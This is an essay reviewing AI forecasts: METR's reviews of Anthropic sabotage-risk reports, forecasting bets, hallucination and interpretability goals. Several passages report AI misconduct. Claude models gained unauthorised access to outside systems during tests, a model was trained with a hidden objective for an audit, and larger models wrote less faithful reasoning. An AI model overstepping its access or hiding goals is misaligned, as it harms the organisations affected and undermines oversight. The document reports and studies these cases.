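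Limited capability is a reason to consider models low-risk only until they improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on this reason, for much weaker models. On the separate danger that AI could speed up AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. It added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

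METR could not have refused the models anyway. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR much more information but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. These redactions make the assessment harder for readers to judge, in addition to the complexity of the systems.

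Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of auditing such claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The closest thing to a refusal has come from the developers. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

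### Why a quiet record proves little

Companies have released opaque language models to the public for four years without a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that such releases are safe. Suppose one forecaster thinks they carry a 5% chance of catastrophe each year and another thinks the chance is zero. The first would still give four years without a catastrophe a probability of 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first about a 45% chance of being right, down from 50%.

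The calculation also treats every year alike, though the models of 2023 could not have caused much of the harm that worries safety researchers now. If METR is right that risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, the quiet years are little evidence of what would happen with more capable ones. Tegmark and Omohundro also distinguished between a world that turns out to be safe and a world where people have good reason to be confident that it is safe, and a quiet record is compatible with either.

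Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

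These incidents support the claim that opaque systems can be unsafe, but they don't show that a readable design would have prevented them. A correctly configured test would have kept the models off the internet whether or not anyone understood how they worked. With a readable model, someone monitoring it during the test might have seen sooner how it represented the situation.

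## How the forecasters did and where they went wrong

Most forecasts about trustworthy AI gave no deadline or odds, so it is hard to say when one has failed. A few people on both sides made bets with dates and judges, and surveys recorded what many others expected.

### Lipstick on the astronaut

In June 2022, image generators could draw the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means understanding or building a whole from its parts and how they fit together.

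Scott Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. A reader called Vitor replied that solving it would take an internal model of the world, and the two bet $100. Under the terms given in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), the best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail.

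| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the bet's judge agreeing that he had won |

Vitor was wrong about the outcome, but the optimists expected it too soon. Alexander claimed victory after three months, counting three passes where graders at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, found only one. The crowd forecast for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's chief executive in 2023, but none did.

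The terms tested whether a model could succeed, not how often, so a model could win even if most of its images were wrong. If each image independently had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten was right would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%, and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts would be about 99%. GPT-4o did much better than this hypothetical model and passed all five prompts on the first try.

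In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, since developers can train on prompts that have been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but scoring that prediction requires a measure of "easy". Marcus found half a dozen failures in under an hour in 2025, so a fair test would give someone an hour to look for failures in the best model of December 2027.

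### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has offered several wagers of his own. In May 2022 Elon Musk suggested that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, proposed five tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, of which an AI would have to pass three. Musk did not reply. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered another bet. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised this offer to $10 million. Musk did not respond to it either.

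Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. The two published the terms in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The loser gives money to a charity that the winner picks. Brundage would give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000.

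At those odds, Brundage's side is a good bet only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so we can infer little from the odds about how confident he was. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Both men promised to donate their stakes win or lose, so the bet only determines who picks the charity.

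In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That is hard to accept for at least one task, translating ordinary written proofs into a form that software can check. A month later, in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Armstrong described doing this for several research papers within two or three weeks. One was 145 pages long and took about 36 hours. Teams of AI agents wrote the Lean code, and Armstrong's method freezes the main statements early so that the agents cannot replace a theorem with an easier one.

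The task isn't finished, because the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and Armstrong's were all in analysis. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) tested models on 341 such translations and found that success depended less on the field than on whether a model could build definitions and lemmas missing from Lean's library. But Marcus and Brundage later limited the task to proofs that rest on results already in such libraries, or within a few pages of them, which removes much of that difficulty.

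Brundage also needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, so Marcus wins if it fails any three. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human help, so Marcus could win even if AI did the other seven perfectly. Neither result will settle whether trustworthy AI needs symbols, because the terms don't specify how the AI must work and a hybrid would count as much as a pure network.

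### Almost everyone expected too little

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, along with a survey of 475 people. Van der Weij pointed out on the forum LessWrong that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

This is good evidence of what researchers believed, but nobody can score it, because the statement has no date and "current approaches" could exclude any training method that developers added later. A survey from December 2024 is more useful because more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated the year when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although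 formal validation could take several years.

That comparison comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

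| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

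Todd blames part of his error on adding where he should have multiplied. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 12% after 30 months, while doubling every six months gives 64%. The score can't keep doubling past 100%, but doubling is often the better guide in the early stages. A commenter on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* who had bet on slow progress admitted to a similar mistake. He said past trends already implied that his side would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

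Many of the misses in the table have the same cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, so many forecasts were too low. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same forecasts might have looked too high. Todd and most others were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

*2025 in AI predictions*, by contrast, found that most of the published predictions it checked about 2025 were too optimistic. As its author acknowledges, selection explains much of the disagreement. People who expect an ordinary year seldom announce it, but a survey also collects their answers. The collection includes Marcus's correct forecast that no single system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025.

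### Promises about hallucination

The most relevant failed predictions on the scaling side were about hallucination, in which a language model states false things as fact. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would greatly reduce the problem within a year and a half or two years, and people would then stop talking about it.

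In April 2025 OpenAI published results from PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. Its older reasoning model, o1, hallucinated on 16% of the questions, compared with 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. The test was deliberately hard, but the results still show that developers had not largely eliminated hallucination.

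Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way models are tested encourages hallucination. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train for high scores therefore encourage guessing. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, a model with confidence p would expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. This suggests that making models larger won't by itself solve hallucination while developers keep rewarding guesses.

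Marcus had the stronger case in this argument. His 2023 slides, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, listed factuality, abstraction, reasoning and compositionality as the four things current AI struggled with.

Other industry predictions with deadlines also failed. The same review of predictions rated Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human in 2025 as mostly false. It also rejected the March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, though that verdict depends on what counts as writing code.

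### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei also set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the tools had to be ready at about the same time.

The deadline could mean the start or the end of 2027, so the goal hasn't formally failed. But it looks unlikely to be met, because in December 2026 Anthropic's own interpretability team still did not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

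The word "most" makes the goal hard to score because undiscovered problems can't be counted. One solution is to plant faults and count how many auditors find. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to the model failed. If auditors later found 18 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%, and they could reasonably claim "most". Real faults could still be harder to find than planted ones, especially in a model that can detect when it is being examined.

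OpenAI set a comparable goal in July 2023, when it gave a new "superalignment" team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

### Do stronger models get easier to understand?

DARPA's chart showed explainability falling as accuracy rose. In 2019 Chris Olah, one of the founders of the work on reading neural networks, suggested a curve with more bends in it, which Evan Hubinger drew in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. As models get stronger, they pass through four stages:

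- Very simple models are easy to follow.
- Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts a task needs and make do with confused mixtures.
- Models near human level are easier again, because they have room for crisp concepts like those people use.
- Models far beyond human level become harder once more, because they use concepts that people don't have.

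If this is right, the trade-off between transparency and capability reverses in the third stage, and scaling up a confused model would make it both more capable and easier to interpret. The curve, like DARPA's chart, was a sketch without units.

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested the hope that scale would make networks easier to interpret in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a network and images that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They treated a unit as more interpretable if people found this easier. Across nine vision models, neither a larger network nor more training data helped. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some of the latest were harder.

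Two studies of language models from the same year were also discouraging. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what individual neurons respond to, then checked how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. The descriptions tended to score lower for larger models. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger and more capable models wrote less faithful chains of thought on most tasks tested.

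These results count against the idea that size alone produces readable neurons, but they don't refute the curve. A large model may contain crisp concepts without giving each one its own neuron, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Design may also matter more than size. Cammarata's altered version of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) was the same size as the original, yet almost all the neurons in its last layer were readable.

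A bigger difficulty is that a model can be at different points on the curve for different abilities. The best systems of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but still miscount coffee mugs, so they might be in the fourth stage for one ability and the second for another. The curve also leaves out the tools people use to study a model. Bills and colleagues got better scores when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, so a network can become easier to understand without changing.

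### Four recurring mistakes

Some forecasters took a current failure for a permanent limit. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann from around the end of 2024, Marcus said that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, because large training runs were not giving companies the results they expected. This had some support as a claim about adding more data, but diminishing returns from that method were weak evidence about what networks could do with others. Developers then made progress by training models to reason at length and giving them more computation for each answer. The best models' scores on FrontierMath rose from about 2% in November 2024 to 94% in under two years.

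Other forecasters treated the accuracy of the best models as fixed, although it kept rising. Rudin's claim that simple models rarely lose accuracy on tabular data held up against the boosted trees of 2018 but not against the pretrained networks that came later. Because such claims depend on which models are being compared, a forecast of "no loss" is incomplete unless it specifies the competing model and the year.

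"Hybrid" is the clearest case of a term loose enough to fit any outcome. In the same interview, Marcus counted AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, Marcus stressed the role of the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, 2026). He also argued, fairly, that the method might not carry over to fields where proofs are unavailable. But if any system with a checker attached confirms the forecast, almost no success in mathematics could count against it.

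Marcus (2026) had asked a better question the month before, about a large release of mathematical results from OpenAI. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or whether the work had gone back and forth between the model and Lean. Forecasters who want credit for predicting hybrids need to say in advance which of those arrangements would count.

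The remaining mistake was to infer demand from what the technology could or couldn't do. Marcus told Hoffmann that hallucinations, if not eliminated, would limit the commercial potential of language models. Hallucinations continued, but OpenAI and Anthropic still reached their combined $100 billion a year. Hallucinations may well have cost them sales, but many customers could check the output or tolerate its errors.

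*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of technical progress but underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

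### Who could test which claim

Access to computing power affected the evidence each group could collect. Anyone with a laptop could check Rudin's claim about tabular data, but checking a scaling law meant training many networks, and doing so at the frontier soon cost more than a university could pay. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that industry models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

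About 67% of respondents to the AAAI survey were academics and 19% worked in companies. The Decoder adds that 53% were in North America. The 76% figure pools everyone's answers, so it doesn't show whether company researchers disagreed, or whether academics doubted scaling because they could not do it. Company leaders made the more accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, but they also knew about unreleased models and decided how much to spend on the next ones, so some of their forecasts partly described their own plans.

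Some forecasters also worked in both academia and industry. Marcus founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at both Google and the University of Toronto, said in a 2018 lecture that language systems worked much better when people gave them no linguistic knowledge, and that the systems learned it themselves. Fortune (2026) printed the remark in an extract from a book by Robert Wright. Hinton's forecast was among the best of the period, though translation systems that learned from examples already supported it in 2018.

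Money more directly affected which forecasts anyone could test. Marcus complained to Hoffmann that venture capitalists would fund only language models. DARPA had offered its explainability teams at most about $2 million a year each, while Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 280 times as many as Steerling-8B, the large interpretable model from Guide Labs.

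Investors had some reason to favor larger networks, since a scaling law let a company estimate what one would achieve before paying for it, and Marcus's 2020 blueprint contained no comparable formula. Networks without the symbolic parts he proposed did far more than he expected. But the other half of his forecast, that a system built to his design would make fewer mistakes, remains untested because nobody has spent $100 million on such a system.
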